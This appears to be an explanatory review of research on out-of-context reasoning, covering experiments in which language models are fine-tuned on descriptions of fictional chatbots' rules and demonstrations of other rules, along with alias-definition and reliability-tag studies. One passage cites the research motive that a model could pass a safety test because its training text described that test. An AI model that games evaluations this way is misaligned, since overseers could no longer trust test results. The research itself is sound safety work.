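# Mixing rule descriptions with demonstrations of other rules during fine-tuning

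## How the experiments are set up

A language model gets most of its abilities from training on a very large body of text. Developers often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller collection of text chosen for some purpose. This collection can describe a behavior or contain examples of it. Since 2023, several research groups have combined the two by describing many rules, giving worked examples for only some of them, and then testing the model on the rules without examples. In several experiments the examples help even with those rules, though it is not obvious why.

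A tiny dataset is enough to show the design. It concerns two fictional chatbots, whose names come from an experiment that Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran on GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models. It has three items:

- the sentence "Oryx answers in French";
- the sentence "Pangolin answers in German";
- an exchange in which a user asks Oryx "How are you?" and Oryx replies "Bien."

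The two sentences are *descriptions*, training texts that state a rule without showing anyone following it. The exchange is a *demonstration*, a training example that shows a rule being followed on a particular input. Oryx's rule has both, so it is an *auxiliary rule*. Pangolin's rule has only a description, and the model will be tested on it, so it is a *held-out rule*. Real datasets are larger, with many wordings of each description (*paraphrase augmentation*) and dozens of demonstrations of each auxiliary rule.

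The experimenter then tests the model with a prompt that names Pangolin, includes the question "What's the weather like?" and ends where Pangolin's reply should begin. The model passes if it answers in German ("Es ist sonnig") rather than English ("It's sunny"). The prompt doesn't mention German, and the fine-tuning data contain no examples of Pangolin speaking it, so a model that reliably answers in German as Pangolin, but not under other names, almost certainly learned to do so from the description.

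Experiments differ in the order of the training texts. Berglund and colleagues put descriptions and demonstrations into one fine-tuning set. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, split the training into two stages and tried two orders. One put auxiliary rules first and held-out descriptions second, and the other put all the descriptions first and the demonstrations second. Anthropic has proposed a similar method for shaping an assistant's character, which trains a model on synthetic documents about how the assistant should behave and then fine-tunes it on demonstrations.

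### With the rule in the prompt and without it

A much easier way to get a model to answer in German is to ask it to in the prompt, and Berglund and colleagues also compared this with fine-tuning. Their models had no training in following instructions, so each prompt began with a fixed set of worked examples from unrelated tasks, followed by "Answer the question in German" and the question. Accuracy was consistently higher with the rule in the prompt than with the rule only in the fine-tuning data, and the gap was larger for the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters than for the one with 6.7 billion. Cook and colleagues used quite different rules, short Python programs and artificial grammars, and mostly newer models from the Qwen3 family. They too found that models follow a rule less reliably after training on it than when it is in the prompt.

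Answering as Pangolin without the rule in the prompt is a case of *out-of-context reasoning*, which means using information learned in training that does not appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues took the term "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, and its meaning still varies a little. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, uses a stricter definition, under which the model must reach a conclusion that takes some non-trivial reasoning, without that reasoning appearing in its context. He gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" has reasoned out of context, but one that first writes that she was born in 1989 has not.

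The model can pass the Pangolin test in two ways. It can write "Pangolin speaks German, so I should reply in German" before replying in German, or it can go straight to "Es ist sonnig". Both use information from training, but only the direct reply meets Evans's criterion. The demonstrations in the 2023 experiment somewhat encourage the first kind of reply, because Oryx's "Bien" comes after a statement, marked as thinking, that Oryx must respond in French. Berglund and colleagues knew about this problem. They used differently worded prompts for the test, read ten outputs per task under their standard prompt, and found no case of the model reciting the description first.

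Reciting can be less blatant than that. A follow-up post, *Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, repeated the experiment on a closely related model and found that many answers named the task. A chatbot whose rule is to give a country's telephone code might write the words "calling code" before the number. The model can then use those words to find the number with ordinary knowledge from its main training. When such answers were excluded, accuracy fell by half, from 34% to 17%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt brought this stricter score back up to about 34%. The post's guess was that the model could perhaps do the task silently all along but didn't know what sort of answer the tester wanted. That is plausible, but the post doubts that it would hold for rules that take more thought.

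### Recalling a rule and acting on it

A passing answer from Pangolin depends on several abilities, and it pays to measure them separately:

- *Recall.* Asked which language Pangolin uses, the model says German.
- *Acting on a stated rule.* Told in the prompt to answer in German, the model does.
- *Acting on an unstated rule.* Given only Pangolin's name and a question about the weather, the model answers in German.

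A model can be good at recalling a rule and at obeying it when the prompt states it, and still fail when it has to do both at once without any cue. Berglund and colleagues tested recall with fifty prompts that the models had not seen in training. Given enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 models got close to the best possible score on this test. Those small models improved much less at acting on the descriptions.

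The largest GPT-3 model was fine-tuned on 300 wordings of each description and 50 demonstrations for each of three auxiliary rules. Under the standard test prompt, it scored 0.0 on Pangolin's rule, which is to answer in German. The same model scored 0.7 on a held-out rule that asks for the opposite of an adjective. The zero comes from a single prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't get from the description to German. In a harder version of the test, where the prompt referred to Pangolin only indirectly, GPT-3 models did answer in German on most inputs under one particular wording of the prompt. *Out of context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, a longer posting of Evans's primer, lists the 2023 experiments as early work on weaker systems and describes GPT-3 as much worse than recent models at combining facts internally.

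The separate measurements help to locate a failure. Suppose a chatbot should give the calling code for Zimbabwe and gives the wrong number. The model may lack this fact, in which case it will also fail with the rule in the prompt. Or it may not have learned the description, in which case it will fail the recall question. The failure looks like trouble turning a recalled description into behavior only if the model passes both checks. Demonstrations of Oryx could help at any of these points, so a higher score for Pangolin does not by itself show how they helped.

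### New subjects and new rules

Suppose the dataset also contains the sentence "Heron answers in French", but no demonstrations of Heron. To answer correctly as Heron, the model has to attach a new name to a behavior it has already practiced in the Oryx demonstrations, so Heron tests transfer to a new subject. Pangolin tests transfer to a new rule, because no demonstration contains the behavior it requires, and only its rule is properly called a "held-out rule".

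Some of the best-known evidence concerns new subjects. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gave famous people meaningless aliases. One training text would define the string "xyz" as Cleopatra, and separate texts would ask and answer questions about xyz, such as what she did and when she was born. Later training texts defined new aliases without any questions, and the researchers tested whether the model could answer questions about those people. It had already practiced the same kinds of question on other people. A good score therefore shows that the model connected a name with a person across separate documents, but not that it could begin doing something it had only seen described.

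One small experiment suggests that new rules are harder for a model to apply. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained a model of about a million parameters on Sudoku-like puzzles, each governed by a few extra rules from a pool of 49. One version of the model received the active rules as short symbolic codes, another received two solved puzzles from which to infer them, and a third received no information about the rules. On new combinations of rules from training, the version with codes solved 99% of puzzles and the version with solved examples solved 95%. The results were different for rules that were missing from training. Each of these rules had several components, such as the type of constraint and whether it applied to rows or columns, and in the hardest cases some of those components had never occurred together in any training rule.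 In those cases, the version with codes did worse than the version with no rule information, while solved examples still helped.

The puzzle experiment is only an analogy for Pangolin. The puzzle model is tiny, has no background in human language, and always has the rules in its input, so the experiment is about carrying out a stated rule and doesn't test memory. Still, it is a reason to ask how new a held-out rule is. "Answers in German" differs from "answers in French" by one word, so a model that has learned from Oryx to "reply in whichever language the description names" has most of what it needs for Pangolin. The dataset has no rule that similar to one about calling codes, so success on a calling-code rule would be better evidence of a general ability to act on descriptions.

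GPT-3 could already write German before fine-tuning, as Berglund and colleagues note among their limitations, so "never demonstrated" means never demonstrated during fine-tuning. The follow-up post tried rules that a model is less likely to have learned in its main training, such as naming the month of a holiday, or giving an object's shape if the input is in capitals and its color otherwise. The larger of two models improved on only two of the new rules, probably the easiest ones, and the smaller model did no better than chance. Results also varied widely between tasks, prompts and training runs, so the exact size of the drop is not very reliable.

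### Three accounts of what the demonstrations do

Why would examples of Oryx speaking French make Pangolin any likelier to speak German?

According to the *link account*, demonstrations teach the model to turn stored descriptions into behavior. In this view, training on the Oryx examples rewards the model for using the sentence about Oryx, and this habit generalizes to the sentence about Pangolin.

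According to the *format account*, demonstrations teach the model only what kind of prompt and answer the task involves. For example, they teach it to reply in a chatbot's voice instead of writing another sentence about chatbots.

On the *description-only account*, descriptions change behavior by themselves, and demonstrations of other rules add little.

Two changes to the dataset would help to tell these apart. One is to delete the Oryx demonstrations. The other is to have Oryx answer in Italian in every demonstration, while the description still gives its language as French.

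| Account | Pangolin, with no Oryx demonstrations | Pangolin, with Oryx demonstrations that contradict its description |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Much less German | Much less German, perhaps less than with no demonstrations, because the data now teach that descriptions are a poor guide to behavior |
| Format | Less German, unless something else supplies the format, such as worked examples in the prompt | About as much German as with truthful demonstrations, because the format is the same |
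| Description-only | About as much German as before | About as much German as before |

Deleting the demonstrations distinguishes the description-only account from the link and format accounts, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other unless the experimenter also supplies the format another way. Demonstrations that contradict their descriptions can do that, but they need to be chosen carefully. If the false demonstrations showed Oryx answering in English, they would train the model to answer chatbot prompts in English, which could make Pangolin more likely to use English whichever account is right. Italian is better, though it may teach the model to use any foreign language except the one in the description. A sensible control would include the same Italian replies from a chatbot with no description. Each account can also be partly true, in which case the size of the change matters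 more than its direction.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran an experiment fairly close to the contradiction test. Each definition in their data carried one of two random strings as a tag. Definitions with one tag agreed with the question-and-answer texts, and those with the other conflicted with them. The model then trained on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, meaning that ordinary training changed how much the model later learned from a given kind of text. The result favors the link account, since false examples made later descriptions of the same kind less effective. But the difference was small, and it concerned new subjects under familiar types of question. The model also did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition.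 The researchers attribute this to simple association between words that appear together, which needs no learned link from description to behavior.

Berglund and colleagues tried something similar with chatbots, attributing conflicting descriptions to two invented news outlets, one more reliable than the other. The fine-tuned model learned to recall what the more reliable outlet had written about chatbots it had no demonstrations for. Early runs that also required the model to act on the reliable description were inconclusive.

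## The first test: fictional chatbots described and demonstrated

Berglund and colleagues worried that a language model might pass a safety test because its training text included papers and code describing the test, even if that text contained no examples of the test. The fictional chatbots are a toy version of this situation. The team first trained models on descriptions alone. When this failed, they tried paraphrasing the descriptions and adding demonstrations of other chatbots. GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 are long out of date, so their scores matter less now than how those scores changed from one version of the data to the next.

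### One sentence repeated 300 times

In the simplest version, the training set contained one sentence about each of seven chatbots, copied 300 times. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on this for up to five passes through the data, then asked it 100 questions per chatbot and averaged the seven scores. The model got at most 6% right, compared with 2% before any fine-tuning. They attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one rule. Extra passes didn't help, and one pass scored higher than five.

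This result counts against the simplest description-only account, since hundreds of exposures to a rule had practically no effect on behavior. But the team found a possible reason that has nothing to do with demonstrations. In their tests, a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to supply his name after "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". It had learned to continue the original sentence, but not to recall the name when given the office. Something similar may happen with 300 copies of a sentence about Pangolin, because the test prompt doesn't begin the way that sentence does.

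The same fact appears in many different wordings in ordinary training text, so the team tried paraphrase augmentation. They wrote five versions of each description by hand, gave samples to ChatGPT, and asked it for thirty varied sentences at a time. They kept only sentences with required words, such as "German", and continued until they had 300 for each chatbot. One was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They also checked by hand that no paraphrase showed a chatbot following its rule, since that would have been a demonstration.

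### Separating the two ingredients

The dataset also included three auxiliary chatbots, each with 300 paraphrased descriptions and up to 50 demonstrations. In total, it had 3,150 documents, of which 150 (slightly less than 5%) were demonstrations. The model went through the data once.

For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on the seven held-out rules was as follows:

| Descriptions | Demonstrations of auxiliary rules | Accuracy |
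|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | None | 2% |
| One wording, repeated | None | At most 6% |
| One wording, repeated | Yes | About 0% |
| 300 wordings | None | 17% |
| 300 wordings | 50 for each of three rules | 37% |

The 17% is probably the accuracy with no demonstrations, though Berglund and colleagues don't say so outright. They describe it as the accuracy with paraphrases, but the graph they cite for it varies the number of demonstrations, and according to its caption, accuracy beats the baseline even with none.

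On this reading, demonstrations help only alongside paraphrases, which also help on their own. The team concluded that paraphrasing was necessary and sufficient for out-of-context reasoning in their setup. That is fair if success means beating an untrained model, but it understates the effect of the demonstrations, which more than doubled the score while making up a twentieth of the data.

In the row with demonstrations and a single wording, the model failed completely, even though it had seen the rules hundreds of times, practiced answering as a chatbot, and seen examples of rules turning into behavior. The demonstrations couldn't make up for descriptions learned in only one form, which is a problem for any account in which demonstrations are the only thing missing.

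Accuracy was above the baseline even when the team paraphrased only a tenth of the repeated descriptions and kept the dataset the same size. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data lowered accuracy only modestly.

Nobody has established which paraphrases help. Berglund and colleagues left this to future research, and *Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* relays their report that generating more in the same way didn't help. The follow-up used GPT-4 to turn the descriptions into poems, reports and other unlikely forms, including an advertisement for a "Sentiment Detective". Accuracy on Pangolin's rule rose from 0% to 20%, and the calling-code rule also improved a lot, but some of the other rules gained nothing. A further batch of paraphrases made no difference. So at least part of the trouble with German came from how the model had learned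 the description, and better descriptions could reduce it without new auxiliary rules.

Accuracy on the auxiliary rules fell, though, presumably because their demonstrations now made up a smaller share of the data. The best ratio of descriptions to demonstrations for the held-out rules may therefore not be the best for the auxiliary rules.

### The line that shows the thinking

The full Oryx demonstration begins with a statement that the model is Oryx, responding to a user in training. The user's question follows, then the thinking line "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French", and then "Bien", marked as spoken out loud.

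With the thinking line, every demonstration contains the chatbot's name, then a restatement of its rule, then the behavior. This directly trains the model to produce a rule when it sees a name, and then to follow the rule it has just written. Without the thinking line, the model would see a French reply to an English question and would have to infer that a sentence elsewhere in the data explained the French.

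This makes a higher score on held-out rules less surprising, but also harder to interpret. Advocates of the link account want to know whether a model learns to use descriptions merely because they agree with behavior, and here the connection is spelled out 150 times. The model might have learned to imitate a visible routine ("name the rule, then follow it"). That would still be a link, but bare examples of French might not teach it.

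The test answers that began by naming the task look like a shortened form of this routine. The follow-up post excluded those answers under its stricter grading. The main experiment has no version with demonstrations that lack the thinking line, so it is unknown how much that line contributed.

### Seven rules with very different scores

The average of 37% is a mixture of near-perfect scores and complete failures. These are the results under the standard prompt, after training on both paraphrases and demonstrations:

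| Chatbot | Rule | Largest GPT-3 | Smallest GPT-3 | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always reply "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in the input | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Narwhal | Give the sentiment of the input | 10% | 10% | 15% |
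| Pangolin | Answer in German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Quokka's rule is the easiest to pass without understanding it, because the description contains the exact words of the correct reply and the reply is the same for every input. A model can do well just by associating "Quokka" with those words. Without Quokka, the largest model's average drops to 25%. The smallest model's average falls from about 10% to under 2%, the same as an untrained model's, so its apparent ability to act on descriptions comes almost entirely from repeating one phrase.

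Raccoon and Aardvark are much better evidence. No description contains the opposite of a given adjective or the code for Australia, so the model has to combine the rule with the input and with something it learned before fine-tuning. The largest model did this more often than not, though writing "calling code" first sometimes helped.

The correct answer for Narwhal is always "positive" or "negative", so a model that understood the task but guessed at random would get about half right. The largest model scored only 10%, so it probably wasn't naming a sentiment at all in most of its answers.

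The zeros for Pangolin and Albatross are odd, because neither rule needs obscure knowledge. One possible factor is interference from the demonstrations, since a demonstration also makes its own behavior more likely, which can get in the way of a different rule. Albatross's answers were difficult to grade by simple word matching, so the team had ChatGPT grade them. Their grading instructions explain how to handle answers in French and include a French reply about the Canadian dollar as an example. Apparently Oryx's French had spread to other chatbots at least occasionally, but the team doesn't report how often this happened or whether Pangolin ever answered in French.

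### Changing the test prompt

The largest GPT-3 model still followed rules, though less often, when Berglund and colleagues changed the layout used in the demonstrations, which suggests that it hadn't learned to follow them only in that layout. It scored 42% in the original layout, which allows a thinking line, and 37% with the standard prompt, which begins "Pangolin is given the input". It scored 34% when asked how Pangolin would respond to an example input, and 29% when given a bare input followed by Pangolin's name. When the question appeared inside what looked like a session of Python code, it scored 19%.

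So most of the ability carried over to unfamiliar layouts, and letting the model write out its reasoning added only five points. The second-largest model did better with the standard prompt (29%) than with the demonstrations' layout (20%). This counts against a very literal version of the format account, in which the model learns the particular arrangement of words around a question, but not against a looser version, in which the demonstrations teach the model to answer in character when it sees a chatbot's name.

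Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered accuracy from 34% to 8% with the example-input prompt and from 19% to 5% with the Python one. The example showed an auxiliary chatbot acting on its description, and Berglund and colleagues hoped it would hint that the model should do the same for the chatbot in question. Under the format account, the example should have helped somewhat, because it shows the format about as directly as possible. The model may have copied the behavior in the example instead of looking for a different rule, but the team doesn't offer an explanation.

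The follow-up post got a large improvement from worked examples, as the previous section described. Its examples came from several chatbots and went straight to the answer, without a thinking line. But they included the opposite of "on" and Quokka's fixed phrase, which are two of the seven held-out rules in the original test, so part of the gain could come from showing the model answers it was supposed to work out. Together, the two results suggest that examples in the prompt can help or hurt depending on what they show, which makes them an unreliable substitute for demonstrations in training.

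Prompts also mattered a great deal in the follow-up, where changing the layout alone could move the overall score between 32% and 50%. The post recommended averaging over several layouts. Surprisingly, varying the layout during training lowered accuracy from 40% to 32%. The post also tested GPT-3.5, a newer model that OpenAI had already trained for conversation, but it did no better. GPT-3.5 tended strongly to explain itself before answering, so it scored only about 13% when the grading excluded answers that named the task.

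### Model size, recall and a two-document test

Under the standard prompt, the four GPT-3 models averaged 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% accuracy, from smallest to largest. Recall did not vary like this across the models once there was enough training data, though larger models needed fewer examples to learn both to recall and to act.

Some of the improvement with model size comes from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, not from being better at turning a recalled rule into behavior. Small models are also worse at these tasks when the rule is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues suggest treating out-of-context accuracy as partly competence at the task and partly a separate ability to apply the rule from memory, but they couldn't find a stable ratio between the two.

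A harder test required the model to combine information from two documents. The prompt referred to Pangolin only by a description, such as an assistant with a "64k-context window". One set of training texts linked that description to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, but no text contained both links. The auxiliary chatbots got extra demonstrations for this test, with thinking lines that spelled out both steps, from description to name and from name to rule.

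The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model had the best average, at 9%. Most scores were close to zero, and German was the one clear exception. It is unclear why German was the worst rule in the easy test but the best in the hard one.

The low average is a poor guide to current models. *Out of context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* recommends a set of 2025 posts by Ryan Greenblatt as a notable update, and one of them reports that recent models can connect two or three facts without writing out the steps. But the models learned those facts during their main training, and answering a question about them is different from adopting a behavior.

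### Auxiliary tasks chosen because they helped

The team had chosen its seven rules ad hoc, so it repeated the size comparison on tasks selected by a more automatic procedure, and larger models again did better. The team started with Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks, and dropped those with long inputs. They then tested a mid-sized GPT-3 model with each task's instructions in the prompt, removed the tasks the model did badly on, and kept the task it did best on in each remaining category. Ten tasks were left after they excluded inputs that gave away the task. Finally, they measured how much different auxiliary demonstrations improved out-of-context accuracy, and included demonstrations of the two tasks that helped most.

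That last step is reasonable for testing whether accuracy grows with model size, which requires scores well above zero, but it makes the replication a bad source for the size of the demonstrations' effect. The two chosen auxiliary tasks were the most helpful of the candidates, so a typical pair would presumably help less. Chance adds to the bias. Suppose each of ten candidate tasks really improved accuracy by 10 points, and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points. The two that looked best would, on average, appear to add about 16 points. New training runs with the chosen tasks would correct for the luck but would still measure the effect of the most helpful tasks.

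The choice also presupposes that some demonstrations help more than others, which a full account should explain. Some tasks may help more because their outputs look more like those of the test tasks, which would fit the format account, or because their descriptions are easier to connect with behavior. The published results don't distinguish these explanations.

The original experiment has a related weakness. Its error bars come from three training runs that used different random seeds but the same data and the same three auxiliary rules. They show how much the score varies from run to run, but not how much it would change with different auxiliary rules.

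### Two news sources that disagree

So far, every description had been true. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained evidence about which source was right. The team calls this evidence "demonstrations", but it consisted of more descriptions without a named source, not examples of the chatbots following their rules. For the other 20, the data contained only the two conflicting descriptions, and the model had to state what each of these chatbots did.

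When TechNews was always right about the 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for the other 20 in 98% of cases. This rose to 100% when TechNews was right 90% of the time, and fell to 92% when it was right 75% of the time. When the two sources were equally reliable, the figure was 60%, close to the expected 50%. At 75% reliability, a model that reproduced the frequencies in the data would have chosen TechNews 75% of the time, so this model came closer to always choosing the more reliable source.

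These scores are much higher than those in the main experiment, and the model achieved them without paraphrases. But it only had to recall a description, not act on it. Unlike Krasheninnikov and colleagues' work, the experiment also did not measure how the model learned from new descriptions afterwards.

### Rewarding German replies

A final experiment used demonstrations without a thinking line. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on paraphrased descriptions of ten chatbots and demonstrations of two. A comparison model got the same data without Pangolin's descriptions. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring function rewards some of a model's answers more than others. The prompts asked, in English, how Pangolin would review a film in one sentence. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and another 10 points for being in German.

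The comparison model never found the bonus. It learned to write enthusiastic English reviews and reached an average reward of 0.95. The model trained on descriptions of Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and reached an average reward of 9.16. The descriptions had made German just likely enough for the model to try it, and the reward then reinforced it. A description can therefore have a large effect on later learning even when it has little visible effect on behavior. Both models were trained on the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the demonstrations mattered.

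One small test of the link account used a version in which Narwhal's description gave its language as Spanish and Narwhal had no demonstrations. If rewarding Pangolin for speaking German had taught the model to obey descriptions in general, Narwhal should have begun to speak Spanish. Its Spanish replies rose from 0.01% to 0.15%. Berglund and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence of a small tendency to follow instructions from training, though the tendency would have to be very small. Narwhal and another chatbot, Barracuda, also started to use a little more German, although nothing in their descriptions called for it.

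A later experiment found a similar effect on learning in a stronger model. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions without demonstrations, using 300 each for Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then trained the model in seven rounds on answers with more and more such words, without mentioning Axolotl. The model trained on the descriptions reached an average of 50% words beginning with vowels after four rounds, while GPT-4o without that training needed all seven. The smaller GPT-4o mini learned no faster with the descriptions.

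Imran and colleagues also tested the connection in reverse. They gave GPT-4o a conversation in which it had apparently been replying in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there was no earlier conversation. The same method failed for Albatross and Axolotl. These results suggest that descriptions can affect a capable model without any demonstrations, though unevenly. But they didn't ask GPT-4o to answer a question as Pangolin, so there is no score to compare with GPT-3's zero. The comparison with the original GPT-4o is also looser than the one in the LLaMA experiment, because the original had no training on descriptions of any kind, and that training alone shortened the model's answers.

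### Explanations the design cannot separate

The best evidence that demonstrations help is still the rise from 17% to 37% in the main experiment, which only compared a dataset with 150 extra documents to one without them. Those documents gave the model practice in answering as a chatbot, but they also matched behavior to descriptions and included a line that stated the rule. Either the link account or the format account could therefore explain the whole 20-point rise.

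It is unclear which rules improved, because the published scores for individual rules all come from models trained with the demonstrations. Quokka's fixed phrase makes up a seventh of the average, so a rise in its score from 0% to 100% would alone account for 14 of the 20 points. In that case, the demonstrations would have done little for the rules that require the model to work out an answer. If the gains came from Raccoon and Aardvark instead, the case for a general ability would be much stronger.

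Better recall could also explain some of the gain. Berglund and colleagues compared recall across model sizes and amounts of data, but not between models with and without demonstrations.

Another training run, with demonstrations of the auxiliary chatbots but no descriptions of them, would have helped a lot. It would also need to omit the thinking line, which itself states the rule. The model would still see Oryx answering "Bien", but nothing in the data would explain why. A fair comparison would require a second run with the same bare demonstrations and the descriptions restored. If both models did equally well on the held-out rules, the format would be enough to explain the gain. If only the model trained with the descriptions improved, the gain would come from the match between description and behavior.

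## The view that demonstrations teach the model to use descriptions

A language model trains by predicting text, and its *training loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. Suppose a user in the training text asks Oryx "How are you?" and the reply begins with "Bien". If the model gave "Bien" a probability of 1%, its loss on that word is about 4.6. Had the model stored "Oryx answers in French" in a form that affected its replies, the probability might be 50% and the loss about 0.7.

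When a description predicts demonstrations elsewhere in the data, training favors using the description over only memorizing its wording. For the link account to be right, this habit must carry over to Pangolin's description, even though using that description never lowers the loss.

A weakness of this argument is that the model can also learn that Oryx speaks French from Oryx's French replies, after which the description hardly helps. The incentive to use descriptions should therefore be strongest when the data contain many rules with only a few, varied demonstrations of each. The chatbot experiments were close to the opposite, with three auxiliary rules and up to 50 demonstrations of each.

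### Definitions with a track record

The alias experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is much better suited to the argument. It used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Knowing that "xyz" means Cleopatra helps answer all six. The researchers rounded dates to the century or decade, because an exact date of birth could identify the person without any definition. The model was Pythia-2.8B, which is openly available and has 2.8 billion parameters.

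A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". In the first stage, one tag was always reliable and the other never was, so the second might link "abc" to Socrates while every answer about "abc" fitted someone else. The second stage contained only new definitions. The main groups were as follows:

| Stage | Definition | Questions in training | Share of people |
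|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable tag, true name | Yes | 25% |
| First | Unreliable tag, false name | Yes | 25% |
| First | None | Yes | 10% |
| Second | Reliable tag, true name | No | 8% |
| Second | Unreliable tag, true name | No | 8% |
| Second | New tag, true name | No | 8% |

In the first stage, the model trained on five of the six questions about each person, and the sixth was the test. The model did better on this test when an alias had a true definition than when it had none. The reliable tag's small advantage after the second stage was consistent across 20 runs, each with new random strings and people randomly regrouped. The team found the same pattern with questions about films, books and other creative works, although the effect looked smaller on the ordinary questions.

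This is stronger evidence for the link account than the chatbot results, because the comparison holds the format constant. The two groups of new definitions have the same layout, appear in the same stage and are equally accurate. The model had equal practice with the test questions for both groups, and those questions contain the alias but not the tag. The training loss on the definitions was nearly identical for the two tags, so the model memorized both kinds equally well. The groups differ only in what the first stage taught the model about their tags. If demonstrations taught only the format, they would help both groups equally.

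A comparison could be badly misleading if the format varied. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught two small models the same invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y". Before that, one model had seen a separate set of facts in five formats, and the other had seen that set only as statements. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first model gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the second never did.

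Earlier training helped even when its facts were false. After training on countries paired with the wrong capitals, the model averaged 68% on two unfamiliar formats, compared with about 1% after training on statements alone. Training on correct pairs gave 98.5%, but it also covered more formats, so the difference between 68% and 98.5% doesn't isolate the effect of using correct facts. The successful test formats closely resembled ones from the earlier training, and scores on less similar formats improved much less. Still, training on a format can raise scores enormously even when the answers contain no useful information, and an experimenter could easily mistake this gain for a model learning to use descriptions.

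### The tag that should have come second

The difference between the two tags could arise because true examples make later definitions more useful, because false examples make them less useful, or both. The link account requires the first effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included a suitable baseline, a third random tag absent from the first stage. If the model learns to rely more on definitions from good sources and less on those from bad ones, definitions with the new tag should fall between the other two in usefulness.

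When the researchers asked for the name directly, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?", the model did best on definitions with the new tag, even though the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger than on the ordinary questions. On this test, a record of accuracy apparently made a definition less useful than no record.

The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this, but they treat it as a failure to generalize fully to a new kind of question, since the first stage never asked for names. The model may have learned to use reliable definitions in a specialized way. It had practiced getting from an alias to an occupation or a century, and that practice may have interfered with producing the name. This would still link descriptions to behavior, but much more narrowly than the link account suggests.

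The order of training also matters. When the team trained the model on all the data together, the reliable tag outperformed the new one. This is encouraging for datasets that mix descriptions and demonstrations, like the one in the main chatbot experiment. But joint training makes the cause harder to identify, because the model learns the new definitions while still learning which tag to rely on.

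### When the effect grows or disappears

If the model learns from a tag's record of accuracy, a less consistent record should have less effect. The team varied how often each tag was right. The two tags had the same effect when both were right half the time, and the difference between them grew as they became more informative. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5% of the time, the model used false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. A tag's overall accuracy could therefore outweigh direct evidence about a particular alias.

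The effect also depended on word order. It was clear only when the name came last, as in tag, alias, name or alias, tag, name. When the name came before the alias, accuracy on the naming questions was very poor and the effect on them disappeared. This is the same "reversal curse" that kept a model from naming the mayor of Icardsville when given only his office. Demonstrations evidently help the model use a definition that already gives the terms in the order the test requires, rather than teaching it a general ability to use anything in its training data.

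The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. This may be partly because larger models have learned more about the people described, since a model can't use "xyz is Cleopatra" to answer a question if it has learned nothing about Cleopatra. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 and the larger GPT-Neo models. The evidence from T5, which has a different architecture, is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. T5 seemed to show no effect in two-stage training on creative works, and its accuracy fell during single-stage training.

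A toy experiment removed the need for prior knowledge by training a small language model from scratch on aliases for the numbers from 0 to 99, with questions asking whether an alias's number appeared in a list of eight. The effect was weak but statistically very clear over 50 runs. With more training questions about each alias, the model easily reached 99% accuracy on new questions, and true definitions stopped making a difference in either stage. The incentive argument predicts this, because training gives a model no incentive to use a definition when it can learn the number from the questions alone.

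The effect also appeared in an image model. Each alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its definition gave a label for every digit, with a strip of black and white pixels as the tag. Each question highlighted one digit and asked for its label. The effect appeared with at least 50 defined grids and grew as more were added. This makes it doubtful that three auxiliary chatbots could teach the same thing from their replies alone, although images and chatbots are so different that the figure of 50 is only suggestive. The thinking line in the chatbot demonstrations may have made up for their small number by spelling out the connection.

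### How one training step affects another

The first stage does not reward the model for learning more from *future* definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model might do so anyway because of how training adjusts its parameters.

Let θ stand for the parameters, D for the loss on a definition and Q for the loss on a question about the same alias. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest. Let d be the gradient of D and q the gradient of Q. A training step of size η on the definition moves the parameters against d:

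θ′ = θ − ηd

For a small step, the new loss on the question is approximately

Q(θ′) ≈ Q(θ) − η(d · q)

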